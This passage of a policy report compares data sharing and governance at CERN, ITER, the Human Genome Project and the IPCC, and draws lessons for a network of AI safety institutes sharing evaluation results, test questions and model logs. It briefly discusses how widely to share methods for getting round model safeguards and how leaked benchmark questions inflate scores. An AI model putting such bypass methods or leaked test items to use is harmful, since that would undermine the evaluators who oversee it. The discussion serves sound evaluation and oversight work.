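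Williams puts the overall loss at 20 to 30 percent of later research and product development, but her estimates for papers alone vary with the method. Her comparison with controls gives a loss of about 12 to 15 percent of the average, while following genes over time gives about 45 percent.

Some of this research may have moved to other genes instead of disappearing. Williams also does not estimate whether Celera did more good than harm overall, and its arrival may have made everyone sequence faster. Because she compares restricted data with free data, her results are better evidence for open terms than for a 24-hour deadline. The most useful detail for the safety institutes may be that academics seem to have avoided data they were allowed to use. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her graduate students. An institute that shares logs under vague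 conditions could similarly discourage its partners from using them.

### Slower sharing at CERN, ITER and the IPCC

CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. CERN's ban on military work makes this requirement easier to meet. Member states may still withhold their own information on security grounds.

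For decades "results" mostly meant papers, and each collaboration kept its data for its members. According to Duellmann, the collaborations worried that open data could threaten their funding, and that outsiders would publish without the strict internal review that collaborations require. The first worry is reasonable, because a funding agency has less reason to help build a detector if its physicists get the data no sooner than anyone else.

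CERN's (2020) data policy for the LHC experiments is a compromise. Papers are free to read at once, with supporting data, and the experiments also release simplified data for teaching. They aim to begin releasing research-grade data, which is good enough for new studies, within five years of the end of each running period. An experiment may hold back data it is still analysing, but must release everything when the collaboration closes. The raw data is not released because it is too large and complicated for outsiders to use, and even members generally cannot access it directly. The negotiations took about a year, and CERN (2023) recalls that nearly all the discussion was about the research-grade data.

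ATLAS first released collision data for public research in July 2024, five and a half years after the data-taking period ended. CERN's *ATLAS releases 2015 and 2016 proton–proton datasets for public research use* describes 65 terabytes of data covering 7 billion collisions. Outsiders need help using these files because they lack the unwritten knowledge physicists gain while building a detector, so ATLAS has started inviting them to CERN for a week of training, according to CERN's *Open data, in practice*. The long delay does little damage in physics, but evaluations of AI models go out of date much too quickly for institutes to wait that long.

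ITER's rules mostly cover inventions. The 2006 agreement separates the intellectual property that members generate for the project from what they bring to it. A member owns what it generates, but must license it free to the others for publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion it may charge, on terms no worse than those it offers anyone else. When a component contains technology its maker already had, the other members generally get a free research licence to whatever they need to use or repair the component. Trade secrets have more protection. The central organisation can use them to run the reactor, but other members may have to negotiate and pay to use them.

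Institutes could use the same distinction in their agreements with developers. A company would keep control of what it brings in, such as the model and details of its training, and the institute would own the tests and scores that the institute produces. Without such a clause, a company could claim that an embarrassing score is confidential because the model is confidential.

IPCC authors prefer peer-reviewed papers, but can use other reports if they assess the quality and let reviewers see a copy. Since the late 1990s, an archive has kept climate data used in the assessments, and for the 2021 report Working Group I also archived data and code behind many of its figures. Much of this data comes from dozens of modelling centres, which must run the same core experiments and publish the output in a common format to take part in the official comparison. Waterston described a similar incentive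 in the genome project, where if a sequence "wasn't out there, it didn't count". The institutes' Network could similarly leave a score out of joint comparisons until the institute that produced it had shared its settings and logs with the other participants.

### What an institute holds

Thurnherr sorts the British and American institutes' information by whether it contains company secrets and whether a leak would help someone misuse AI or build more capable systems. If neither is true, she would share it with the whole Network by default. If either is true, she would keep it from the Network for now, though an institute might still show it to one trusted ally. Unclear cases need individual decisions.

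The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators share information by default but withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil a test. It distinguishes between what evaluators can tell the public, trusted bodies such as other institutes, and the developer, who may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. The AI Security Institute calls the paper a case for maximum transparency, although much of it is about what to withhold.

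These two papers and the Network's joint exercises suggest roughly the following limits.

| Material | How far it can usually travel | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and reporting standards | Public | Some methods draw out dangerous abilities |
| Testing software | Public | It may include attack tools or private tasks |
| Aggregate scores | Public once the model is released | Earlier release could cost the institute its access |
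| Test questions | A sample public, the rest with a few institutes | Later models may train on them |
| Records of model behaviour | Partner institutes, after removing sensitive parts | They can contain questions, attacks and company secrets |
| Dangerous biological or cyber material | Vetted people who need it | Misuse |
| Confidential company information | The institute that received it, unless the company agrees | Theft and loss of trust |

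Evaluation scores are easy to share but mean little on their own. The Network's members already agree on reporting methods and margins of error, and the Canadian institute also wants evaluators to disclose any conflict of interest. This could be awkward for the institutes themselves. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill for access to the next model has an interest in not offending that developer, and ought to tell readers so.

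Records of model behaviour are probably the most useful thing for partners to exchange. In 2024, the American and Singaporean teams needed each other's logs to explain why their scores on the same mathematics test differed. The genome centres likewise reassembled one another's raw data to look for mistakes. Sharing that data endangered no one, whereas a log from a cyber test might contain a working attack.

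The two papers disagree about how far to trust the Network. The Canadian institute lists the Network's members among the bodies that could be sent, securely, methods for getting round a model's safeguards. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share methods in this much detail, because every new recipient is another possible leak. If each institute had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking a file, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4 percent with two institutes (1 − 0.98²) and about 18 percent with ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Because the risk rises with each recipient, a general description of an attack could go to everyone, but the working version should go to very few.

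For dangerous datasets, the Canadian institute suggests publishing an account of how experts made and checked the questions, perhaps with harmless invented examples. Readers could then see how careful the experts were, but they couldn't spot wrong answers in the unpublished dataset, so at least one other institute should check it.

### Why publishing a test can spoil it

Publishing a test can affect the models it is later used to measure, whereas the Human Genome Project could publish its sequence without changing anyone's DNA. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, which may include the test's questions and answers. A model trained on that text may recall an answer instead of working it out. If it does, its score is a poor guide to how it would do on new problems.

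This can happen without anyone cheating. People copy questions into papers, forums and lists of solutions, and a filter that searches for the exact wording will miss a paraphrase or translation. Test writers sometimes add a "canary string", a unique run of characters that developers can search for to exclude the file from training. It works only if developers look for it and every copy still includes it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute points out that developers can also use a published test to generate similar questions for training, so a model can become good at the test without seeing the original.

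GSM8K, the mathematics test that the institutes used in 2024, had been public since 2021. Researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems of similar difficulty to find out whether models had memorised the old ones. They reported in 2024 that some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although most of the leading models showed little drop.

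The Canadian institute recommends keeping part of every benchmark private and comparing scores on the two parts. Suppose a model has memorised a fifth of the public questions and gets 60 percent of all other questions right. It will score 60 percent on the private part and 68 percent on the public part (the memorised 20 percent plus 60 percent of the remaining 80). But if an institute split 156 questions, the size of the Network's 2025 fraud test, into equal halves, the margin of error on the gap would be about 15 points, and the institute could easily miss an 8-point gap. Reducing the margin to 8 points would take about 275 questions in each half.

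How much of a test to withhold is still in dispute. The Canadian institute thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially, and that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are well placed to guard the withheld part because they are impartial. In its July guidance, the Network also mentions hiding only the answers, which helps less when a competent person can work them out.

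Private questions also become less reliable with use, because testing a closed model often requires an institute to send them to the developer's servers, where the developer could keep them. The access agreement should forbid this, but the institute should still retire questions after a few uses. It could then publish the retired questions so that others could check the old results, much as CERN's experiments release data once they have finished with it.

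### Whether daily release would work for evaluations

Test results for open-weight models are the closest match to the genome project's data, because there is no unreleased product to protect and an institute needs no permission to publish. It could post scores, settings and code for most tests as soon as it had checked them. Results on biological or cyber misuse would need more care, because an attacker could use a ranking to choose which model to download.

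Olson's objection to releasing data overnight is stronger for AI safety tests than it was for DNA sequences in 1996. Faults in the test environment may have caused some of the agents' failures in the 2025 cyber tests. Scientists could correct a misread letter of DNA later with little harm, but a wrong safety score might influence a company's decision to release a model before anyone corrects it. A deadline of two or three weeks would leave time to read the logs and ask a partner to repeat a few tasks. Institutes could also label early scores as preliminary, as the Sanger Centre did with its unfinished sequence.

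An institute with pre-release access to a closed model cannot publish immediately without breaking its agreement. It could promise to publish on the day the model is released, listing what it tested, the scores, and the reason for anything it left out. The repository planned in the Paris Declaration would be a good place for these reports. Developers could ask for deletions on agreed grounds, such as a trade secret or an unfixed weakness, but would have no general right to delay publication.

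Such a rule would be much harder to enforce than it was in the genome project. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust could threaten to leave Germany out because they could finish the genome without German help. The Network has no dominant funder. It would also gain little by expelling the American institute for withholding results, because the other members would still want that institute's methods and its help with American developers.

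Funders have more power over alignment research. The British-led Alignment Project could have required grantees to release code and results within a few months, and future funds still could. They would need an exception for work that also makes models more capable, since, as Thurnherr notes, research that makes AI safer often makes it more reliable and so more useful. They would also need to protect junior researchers' careers. The genome project revised its rules several times so that outsiders could use the data while the people who produced it still got credit for the first big analysis.

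### Tiered access and secure facilities

Geneticists gave up immediate open release for some data. When they began to collect DNA along with the medical records of thousands of people, the NIH set up a database with two tiers. Anyone could see summary statistics, but researchers had to apply for individual records. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a sample of a person's DNA could sometimes use the summary statistics to tell whether that person had been in a study. The NIH then restricted the statistics as well, and reopened most of them ten years later. Institutes should expect to make similar mistakes about what an aggregate score reveals, and to tighten access to some material and loosen it for other material later.

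A disclosure schedule would help. Security researchers who find a flaw in software often give the company 90 days to fix it before they publish. An institute could tell a developer about a weak safeguard at once, tell selected partners a few weeks later, and publish a general account after the repair. But developers can rarely prove they have fixed a safeguard completely, so some working attacks might never become public.

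Someone also has to decide which institutes belong in which tier, and the Canadian paper does not specify who. If members assign tiers by security and bargaining power alone, an institute like Kenya's could write tasks for a joint test and never see how the models behaved on them. A fairer rule would give every institute the logs for the tasks it wrote, unless the logs contain dangerous information that the institute did not already know.

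A secure facility lets outside researchers work with sensitive material while it stays with the host. National statistics offices already let approved researchers analyse tax or health records in a guarded room or on a monitored remote system, and staff check the results before releasing them. An institute could likewise let a foreign colleague read its transcripts and rerun the scoring. The colleague would take home a report on whether the evaluation was sound, but no copy of the data. This is safer than sending files to ten countries, but the visitor needs a security clearance, the host has to pay for supervision, and the host's government can cancel the visit.

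Institutes could avoid some of the travel by using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that runs an agreed program while hiding the data from the machine's owner. An institute could supply private questions, a developer could supply its model, and both would receive only the score. But people have found many of the errors in joint tests by reading transcripts, which this arrangement would hide. Researchers have also broken the protection on several kinds of enclave.

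Tiers make more sense for material that partners need to keep and reuse, such as private test questions. A facility is better when a single stolen copy could do lasting harm, as with a model's weights or detailed instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. In both cases, outsiders have to trust the institute about which questions it used. To let them check, the institute could publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file of questions, before the test begins. Once it retires and publishes the questions, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and see whether the file has changed.

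## How governments protected their national interests

A government that joins a joint project wants to know what it will pay, what its companies and scientists will get, whether other members can outvote it, and how it can leave. The founders of CERN and ITER settled these questions in treaties. The genome project's funders dealt with them through grants, and the IPCC's members gave every government the chance to object.

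| Project | Who pays | How members decide | What a member gets back | What happens if one leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Members, by national income | One vote each | Contracts, with a limited preference for countries that have few | The others share its costs |
| ITER | Members, in fixed shares, mostly in kind | Unanimity on major questions, otherwise weighted votes | Contracts at home and licences | It still owes its components |
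| Human Genome Project | Each funder pays its own centres | Agreement among funders and centres | Skills and credit at home, data for everyone | Another centre takes the region |
| IPCC | Governments, voluntarily | Consensus | A say over the summaries | It loses that say |

### Votes and contracts at CERN

Germany pays about a fifth of CERN's budget and the smallest members pay less than 1 percent, but each member has one vote on the governing council. Most decisions need only a simple majority. Approving the budget requires a two-thirds majority of the members voting, and admitting a new member requires unanimous agreement.

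CERN's council bases contributions on net national income, which is roughly what a country earns in a year minus the wear on its buildings and machines. It averages income over several years, so a recession changes a country's bill only gradually. It can also cap any member's share or make allowances for special circumstances.

CERN's small members could formally outvote the countries that paid most of its budget, but the approval of the LHC in 1994 suggests that this power was limited in practice. That June, 17 of the 19 members were ready to approve the machine, but Germany and Britain held out. They argued that France and Switzerland, as hosts, gained the most from the laboratory and should pay more for it. The other members could not realistically build the LHC without two of their largest contributors, so they waited to approve it until December, after the hosts had agreed to pay extra.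 Two years later, Germany wanted to spend less because of the cost of reunification. The council cut every member's contribution by roughly 8 or 9 percent, and CERN had to borrow money to finish the LHC.

Germany and Britain were arguing about fair return, the expectation that a state's industry or scientists will receive work in proportion to what the state pays. CERN's purchasing rules meet this expectation only partly. Officials divide each country's share of contracts by its share of the budget to see which countries have a poor return. If a company from one of those countries bids within 20 percent of the lowest price, it may win the contract by matching that price. CERN pays no more than it otherwise would, but no country is guaranteed a fixed amount of work.

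CERN's ban on military work made majority votes easier to accept, because the council could not draw any member state into a weapons programme. West Germany joined as a founder while the Allied powers still restricted its own nuclear research. The safety institutes cannot copy this rule, because some of their most important tests measure cyber and biological capabilities of military interest.

CERN has also had to end a partnership with Russia. Russia was an observer, not a member, and its institutes worked on the detectors under a cooperation agreement. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status and let the agreement expire on 30 November 2024. Around 500 scientists at Russian institutes lost their access, though Russians working for institutes elsewhere could stay. Other countries had to supply equipment and money that Russian institutes had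 promised for upgrades. Because the agreement had an end date, the detector groups had more than two years to find replacements. The council kept its separate agreement with the international laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow, despite Ukrainian objections.

### Fixed shares and rivals at ITER

ITER's members agreed on shares of the construction work instead of using an income formula. The European Union, as host, is responsible for five-elevenths and each of the other six members for one-eleventh, so India has the same share as the United States. The agreed shares for running the reactor are different: 34 percent for the EU, 13 percent each for Japan and the United States, and 10 percent for each of the other four members.

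ITER's members contribute mostly parts, so they assigned each component a fixed credit, measured in units worth $1,000 each at 1989 prices. A member gets the same credit for a magnet whether it makes the magnet cheaply or runs far over budget, which protects the other members from its overruns.

ITER provides fair return by having each member spend most of its contribution at home. This makes the project easier to defend in seven national parliaments, but it has also led to long arguments among the members over changes to components. The governing council must agree unanimously on major questions, such as a change in the cost shares. On other matters the members seek consensus, and if they fail they can hold a vote weighted by contribution.

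ITER's members also bargained over who would host the reactor. From 2003 to 2005, Japan and the European Union both wanted it, and the other members were divided between them. Japan gave up its bid in exchange for a fifth of the central organisation's staff posts, the right to nominate the first director-general, and some of Europe's manufacturing contracts. Europe also agreed to pay half the cost of new fusion research facilities in Japan. Although the deal was expensive and probably contributed to the scattered management that later caused so much trouble, Japan stayed in the project.

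The United States left ITER after Congress stopped funding the design work in 1998. The other partners continued with a smaller reactor that would cost about half as much, and the United States returned in 2003. The 2006 treaty made leaving much less attractive, because a member that withdraws still owes the full cost of its components. The treaty was less effective at making members pay on time. For 2008, Congress provided about $11 million of the $160 million the administration had requested for ITER.

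Russia has remained a member of ITER since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, and the reactor needed a ring-shaped magnet, nine metres across, that Russia was making. The magnet left St Petersburg by ship in November 2022 and reached France early the next year. CERN's members could afford to replace Russia's contribution, but ITER's members would have had to find another factory for a part that had taken years to make. Mutual dependence keeps rivals cooperating, but it also limits how the other members can respond when one of them behaves badly.

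### How China joined the genome project

The Human Genome Project had no treaty, council or common budget. Each funder paid its own centres and decided how much to spend, so a government could protect its interests by choosing what to fund. The money, jobs and new skills stayed in the country that paid for them.

Patents were the main dispute between governments in the Human Genome Project. In 1991 and 1992 the US National Institutes of Health applied for patents on thousands of gene fragments. Britain's Medical Research Council disliked the idea but filed its own applications to give Britain something to bargain with if the Americans succeeded. Both agencies had dropped their applications by 1994. In 1996 the Bermuda Principles removed most of the remaining incentive to file.

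China's entry into the Human Genome Project shows how easily a loose consortium can admit a newcomer. In 1999 a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led by Yang Huanming, asked to sequence part of the genome. The other centres assigned it about 30 million letters of DNA, provided it followed the same rules on accuracy and data release. No government had to amend a treaty or recalculate payments, and the group finished its draft within about half a year.

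China's participation was also easier because it required few concessions. China had introduced rules in 1998 to control the export of its citizens' genetic material, but most of the DNA in the project came from anonymous volunteers in Buffalo, New York, so Chinese scientists could take part without sending any Chinese samples abroad. The other centres did not have to give China any secrets, since they were already putting their data online. If the Chinese group had failed, another centre could have sequenced its region of the genome.

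### What governments change in IPCC summaries

The IPCC's members protect their interests mainly through consensus approval, a rule that a text is adopted only if no participating government objects. They apply it most strictly to the summary for policymakers, the part that ministers and journalists read. At a meeting that usually lasts about a week, the chair puts each sentence of the authors' draft on a screen and asks for comments, and small groups negotiate the difficult ones separately. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the full report, which governments accept as a whole without editing it line by line.

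In 2016 Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts of several IPCC summaries with the approved versions and found that most had grown, by 17 to 53 percent. Governments asked for more examples, more explanation and more about their own concerns, although the usual fear is that they cut whatever embarrasses them. In the one summary the researchers followed from start to finish, the authors made most of the changes before the final meeting, in response to written comments. Summaries shrank mainly when the subject was politically sensitive and governments could not agree.

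At an IPCC meeting in Berlin in April 2014, several developing countries objected to charts in the draft summary on reducing emissions. The charts grouped countries by income and showed how fast each group's emissions were growing. Other governments could have used them against the developing countries in the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. The charts were removed from the summary but remained in the full report, where far fewer people would see them.

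In return, the panel gets statements that governments find hard to disown. At a 1995 meeting in Madrid, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a finding that humans were affecting the climate. The approved sentence, which refers to a "discernible human influence", was more cautious than some authors wanted, but both governments had accepted it. E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* quotes Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton professor and long-serving IPCC author. He thinks the panel has been "singularly successful" at winning the trust of all governments, which let them negotiate from the same science.

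The safety institutes would have trouble using this method for test results. Unlike a sentence about greenhouse gases, which affects nearly every country, a sentence about an unsafe model may affect one company, whose home government would have an obvious reason to object. The institutes could more easily approve general statements, such as those about how reliable a type of test is. The Network did roughly this in February, when it published the points its members agreed on and listed the others as open questions.

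International aviation rules let a country opt out of a safety standard without blocking it. According to Microsoft's essay collection, two-thirds of the UN civil aviation agency's council can adopt a standard. A country that won't follow it can file a "difference", a public notice of how its own rules deviate. Other countries may then restrict its airlines. The institutes could protect a dissenting member's position in the same way, by letting it publish its reasons while the others go ahead.

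### The American exit from the IPCC

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to leave dozens of international bodies, including the IPCC (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). The IPCC replied the next day that participation is voluntary and open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, "with or without a formal announcement".

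The United States had no IPCC membership to cancel. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal explains that a government leaves the panel by no longer attending meetings, nominating authors or paying, and the United States had stopped doing these things in early 2025. It missed the Hangzhou meeting that year, its first absence since the panel began in 1988, and then the next meeting, in Lima.

The loss of US funding is significant but manageable for the IPCC. The United States had given about $67 million over the panel's history, around 30 percent of all voluntary contributions and more than four times as much as the EU, the next largest direct donor. It gave nothing in 2025. e-mc2.gr's *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* puts the panel's annual budget at about $9 million and reports that its trust fund recently fell by roughly 30 percent, partly because other countries'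 support was also uneven. A few rich governments could easily make up the difference, as they did when the first Trump administration stopped paying in 2017.

American scientists have mostly continued their work with the IPCC. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from American institutions on the three main reports now in preparation, although the US government had nominated none of them. Universities and charities have raised money for their travel. An American, Ko Barrett, was interim secretary of the IPCC before its October meeting. But the US government has given up its say over the summaries. Pielke similarly argues in *Leaving the IPCC and UNFCCC is Bad for the United States* that governments use such bodies to exert political influence and lose it when they leave.

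The governments that stayed have caused the panel more trouble this year. At six meetings in a row, they failed to agree on when to publish the three reports. One side wants all three published in 2028, in time for the second "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on climate impacts and emission cuts after the stocktake.

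Governments that favour a slower schedule for the IPCC's reports argue that a rushed one would exclude scientists and officials from poorer countries. The IPCC chose the reports' authors only in August 2025. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables left at the end of the October meeting. Two would finish all three reports between April and October 2028, and a third would finish the last one in February 2029. Russia called the slowest, which ends in July 2029, "the ideal one". Under all four, only the first report would be ready before the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so governments that want a faster schedule have already lost part of what they wanted. An envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty".

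The dispute then spread to the budget, because some countries objected to spending plans that seemed to favour one timetable. Without an agreed budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have spent the money it already had. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks reports that governments approved a partial budget at a three-day online meeting and put off the timetable again. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, called this a "severe compromise". Fewer than ten African countries managed to take part, after more than 30 had warned about unreliable electricity and internet connections. This suggests that the complaints about unequal participation are at least partly justified. The next meeting is in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

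Requiring consensus is riskier for a budget than for a scientific summary. The IPCC can leave out a sentence that governments dispute, but it may have to stop work if they cannot agree on a budget. A joint fund for AI safety institutes would be safer with CERN's two-thirds rule, or with a rule that last year's budget continues until members agree on a new one.

### Dividing a $100 million fund

Suppose the ten members of the Network set up a joint fund of $100 million a year. Under CERN's formula, each member would pay a share equal to its income divided by the total income of all members. The table uses rounded 2024 GDP instead of net national income, which would give slightly different shares. France belongs to both the Network and the EU, so the EU's figure excludes France to avoid charging it twice.

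| Member | GDP ($ trillion) | CERN's income rule ($ million) | Income rule with a 25 percent cap ($ million) | ITER-style shares, Britain as host ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29.2 | 46.5 | 25.0 | 7.1 |
| EU without France | 16.2 | 25.8 | 25.0 | 7.1 |
| Japan | 4.0 | 6.4 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| United Kingdom | 3.6 | 5.7 | 10.4 | 35.7 |
| France | 3.2 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| Canada | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
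| South Korea | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Australia | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Singapore | 0.55 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| Kenya | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 7.1 |

The members' total income is about $62.8 trillion, of which the United States accounts for $29.2 trillion, so its share would be 46.5 percent. That contribution would be at least three times the American institute's whole budget, and Congress would be unlikely to pay it. A cap of 25 percent would solve this problem by making other members pay more. Because the EU's share is also slightly above the cap, the remaining eight members would together pay $50 million instead of about $28 million.

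In the ITER-style version, the host takes five shares and every other member takes one, as in ITER's construction. With ten members, this makes 14 shares of about $7.1 million each. Britain already coordinates the Network and would be a natural host, but it would pay six times as much as under the income rule, and Kenya would pay nearly 40 times as much. Equal shares were tolerable in ITER because all seven members were large economies, but the Network's members differ much more in economic size. They could negotiate other fixed shares, but they would then have to argue over the numbers that a formula is meant to settle.

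Kenya might contribute work instead of money. Suppose the members agreed to credit it $200,000 for each set of agent tests it translated into Kiswahili and whose grades it checked, whatever the work cost. One set a year would cover Kenya's bill under the income rule. Under equal shares, Kenya would have to supply about 36 sets a year, far more than anyone would want.

The members would also argue about how to allocate votes. With one vote each and a two-thirds rule, seven members could pass a budget. The seven that pay least under the income rule would contribute only $21 million of the $100 million, so they could commit the other three to spending $79 million. If votes were proportional to payments, the United States could block any two-thirds decision alone, and with the EU it could pass one against everybody else. The cap would limit each of them to a quarter of the votes, which is too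 few to block a decision alone. The members would also have to decide whether France should have a vote in addition to the EU's.

Fair return would be difficult too, since good evaluators are concentrated in a few countries. If American teams won $30 million of the work, CERN's ratio for the United States would be 30/46.5, or about 0.65, and American politicians would complain. If Kenyan teams won $1 million, Kenya's ratio would be above 5. Both results could be sensible if the fund was choosing the best proposals. A rule like CERN's, which favours a country with a low ratio only when its bid is about as good as the best one, would do less damage than a promise to spend each member's money in its own country.

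### The dispute over British access

None of these arrangements covers access to private companies' models, which is what the institutes need most. The American government showed in 2026 how much control it has over that access.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access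 to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with Britain's AI safety institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The request was meant to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

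By then, Anthropic had already withheld another model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It announced that it would limit the model to a group of American organisations and promised to work with the government on wider access. Accounts differ on the order of events. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) says Anthropic restricted the model after the request, while Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes the September launches as the second time in a month that the institute had gone without access. The companies reportedly raised no objection.

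On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the story and described the change as a sign of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. Two days before the report, the president's AI task force had also told developers to report security incidents. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented, and the reports do not explain the reversal. British arguments may have persuaded American officials, or the officials may simply have finished their own review. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain was preparing at the time to call for international regulation of AI. Britain did not have to abandon that plan to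 regain its access.

The interruption lasted only 17 days, but that is a long time in pre-release testing. Once a model is public, the institute can still use it as a customer would, but it has lost the chance to find a dangerous weakness before anyone else can exploit it, and perhaps the deeper access that developers give their testers. The White House needed no law or formal order to cause the interruption in September, because both companies depend on its goodwill and neither had any legal duty to the British.

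### China outside the Network

China has never had this kind of access. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, alongside the United States and Britain, but it did not help found the Network a year later. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state research bodies presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. That July the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would be based in Shanghai and open to developing countries outside the Network.

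Direct talks on AI between the United States and China have achieved little. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for the first formal dialogue. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In November that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an important principle, but it did not commit either side to any testing. The gap between the two countries has since widened, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a policy dialogue held in July.

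China is unlikely to become a full member of the Network for now. NIST says it wants the Network's practices to counter authoritarian influence, and the United States would probably leave if the other members admitted China over American objections. ITER is a less encouraging precedent than it looks, because rival governments joined it to build a machine that none of them could use as a weapon.

The genome project is a better model. China could run agreed tests on open-weight models, including its own, and publish the scores and settings in the Network's format. Nobody would need to show China an unreleased model or a dangerous dataset, and another institute could repeat every test. If relations then broke down, the other members would lose a contributor but would not have exposed any secrets. They could also copy CERN and use an agreement with a fixed end date, because letting an agreement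 lapse is easier than revoking a membership. The plan's weakness is that it leaves out each side's most capable closed models, which the other side most wants to know about.

### Which safeguard would have helped

Voting would not have helped in the British dispute. Nine members of a CERN-style council could have condemned the American request, but the models belonged to American companies governed by American law. A consensus rule would have helped even less, because the United States could have blocked the condemnation.

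Britain also lacked the leverage that the genome project's funders had over Germany, because only Anthropic could supply Mythos 5.1. The British institute could use open-weight models, but these did not help it assess the model Anthropic was about to release.

A treaty like ITER's would have given somewhat more protection. If the United States had promised early access as its in-kind contribution, the White House's request in September would have broken an agreement. However, governments rarely give up their right to act on national security, and even CERN's convention lets members withhold information for that reason. An AI treaty would surely contain a wider exception, but it might still have required the Americans to give notice, state their reasons and set a date for access to resume. The British had no public warning, whereas CERN's council gave its Russian partners more than two years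 to prepare.

An arrangement closer to the bargain over ITER's site might have worked better. American officials said they wanted to secure their own systems first, and the British institute has far more money than its American counterpart. The two governments could agree in advance that British testers would join the American review, at an American site if necessary, and would report home only after a fixed number of days. The American government would get more testers during the period it cares about, and the British government would learn about a dangerous weakness before the public did.

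This would depend on the Americans wanting British help, and they could still cancel it. It would also have to start well before a launch. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol were already public when the White House's request became known, so even a two-day delay at that point would have come too late to allow testing before release.

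## How public projects kept pace with private competitors

Even an institute with early access to a model has to finish testing by a launch date the company chooses. The Human Genome Project faced similar pressure in 1998, when a new company announced it would sequence human DNA years before the public centres planned to.

### Celera's challenge to the genome project

Craig Venter founded Celera Genomics that May with Perkin-Elmer, a leading maker of sequencing machines. He planned to finish in three years, four years ahead of the public project, and to sell access to a database. According to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, he also intended to release data only every three months. The public project objected that its own rule was daily release. Venter replied that quarterly release was much closer to nightly release than to none.

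Celera saved time by sequencing the genome without mapping it first. In its method, called whole-genome shotgun sequencing, machines read short pieces from random places across the genome, and software worked out how they fitted together. The public centres also assembled random pieces, but only within one mapped fragment at a time, so their software had far fewer pieces to fit together at once. Celera's method had worked on the fruit fly by May 2000, but Strivens (2000), in *Life Will Never Be the Same*, reported that geneticists were still arguing about whether it suited larger genomes such as the human one.

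The public project responded with more money and earlier deadlines. Within days the Wellcome Trust nearly doubled its support for sequencing at the Sanger Centre. In October 1998 the project's leaders moved the finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a working draft by the end of 2001. Five months later they brought the draft forward to the spring of 2000. American funders also concentrated their money on three large centres, so fewer people had to agree whenever the plan changed, though smaller laboratories lost work.

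Aiming for a draft first saved so much time because the last few percent of a sequence takes a disproportionate amount of reading. If a centre reads random pieces of a fragment until it has covered each letter c times on average, it misses a share of about e⁻ᶜ of the letters, where e is roughly 2.718. At four-fold coverage, which was typical of the draft, it misses about 1.8 percent. Nine-fold coverage reduces that to about 0.01 percent but takes more than twice as much reading.

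The draft's main defect was that parts of its sequence were out of order. To cover a fragment of 150,000 letters four times, a centre needs 1,200 pieces of 500 letters. On average these join into about 22 separate blocks (1,200 × e⁻⁴), and the centre may not know their order. At nine-fold coverage, the pieces would usually join into one block. Biologists looking for a gene could often use the draft as it was, and the centres closed most of the gaps later.

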